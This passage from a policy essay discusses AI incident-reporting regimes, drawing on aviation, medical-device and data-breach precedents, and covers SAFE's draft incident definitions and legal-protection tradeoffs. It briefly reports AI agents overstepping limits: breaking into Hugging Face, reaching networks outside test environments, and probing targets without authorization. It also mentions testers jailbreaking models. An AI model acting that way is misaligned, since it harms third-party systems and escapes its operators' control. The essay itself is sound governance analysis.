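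For outside testers, the rule on medical devices is a better model than NASA's. NASA's rule requires the violation to be accidental, and the hypothetical researcher jailbroke three models on purpose. A law could instead keep her report to a developer or regulator from being used against her in a private lawsuit unless she knew it was false, as the device rule does for hospitals. The device rule doesn't protect manufacturers' own reports this way, and a law on AI testing needn't protect developers' own reports either.

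#### An agreed definition of an incident

A company can avoid reporting a failure by deciding that it doesn't count. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study in which Kesari examined state laws that exempted companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies didn't report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

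The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry group, wants clearly scoped definitions and warns that not every near miss or worrying signal should require a formal report. That is reasonable, because people jailbreak chatbots constantly and reporting every trivial case wouldn't be useful. But hospitals show the risk of letting those who would have to report harm decide what counts as harm.

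It would be safer to define incidents by events that a computer can log, such as an agent reaching a network outside its test environment. Staff could argue later about how serious the event was. The logs would also help find incidents that nobody reports, as position data did near Washington.

### Current proposals for AI

SAFE's draft already defines incidents partly by what the AI did. According to Axios, members would report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. They would also report some near misses. The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing the target was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. If OpenAI had been a member, it would therefore have had to report the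 Hugging Face break-in.

Members would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to describe their fixes. They would also have to keep the prompts and records of what the agent did. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

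As a private group, SAFE can't protect its members from lawsuits. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that the group will focus on learning rather than blame, but within existing legal obligations. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't members of the alliance behind the draft when it came out in August. SAFE might therefore have missed the summer's best-known incidents.

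Other proposals give the government a larger role. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) calls for a voluntary federal hub with legal guarantees of confidentiality. People reporting incidents could choose to share their names only with the hub's staff. The paper argues that existing databases, which lack such guarantees, mostly collect incidents that have already been in the news. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar hub.

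CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes also requiring that certain incidents be reported to an independent body. Wei and Heim think learning and punishment usually need separate systems, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. California's compulsory reports of critical safety incidents could therefore exist alongside a confidential system for near misses, much as aviation has both the NTSB and NASA's confidential reporting system.

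### What protection would cost victims

Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. He noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course even if no one reports it, whereas the public may never hear about an AI incident unless the company discloses it voluntarily. This makes voluntary reports more valuable, but a company could also demand a lot in exchange for them.

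Legal protection could also deprive injured people of evidence. The Raines have their son's conversations with ChatGPT, but only OpenAI has the internal records of what its staff knew before releasing the model. If a new law let the company withhold those records as safety analysis, the family might be unable to prove that managers ignored a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harm, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other duties in a proposed framework for governing frontier AI.

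The evidence that legal protection leads to more reports is fairly weak. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. But the survey recorded only intentions, and hospitals still miss many harmful events despite the privilege they got in 2005.

A narrow law could limit how much confidentiality harms victims. It might protect the analysis that a developer writes after an incident and sends to an independent body, but not the test results, agent logs and staff emails that the analysis draws on. The developer would have to preserve those records, and couldn't make them confidential by attaching them to its report. The Raines' lawyers could then find out what OpenAI's tests showed and who saw the results, even if they couldn't read the company's later explanation of what went wrong.
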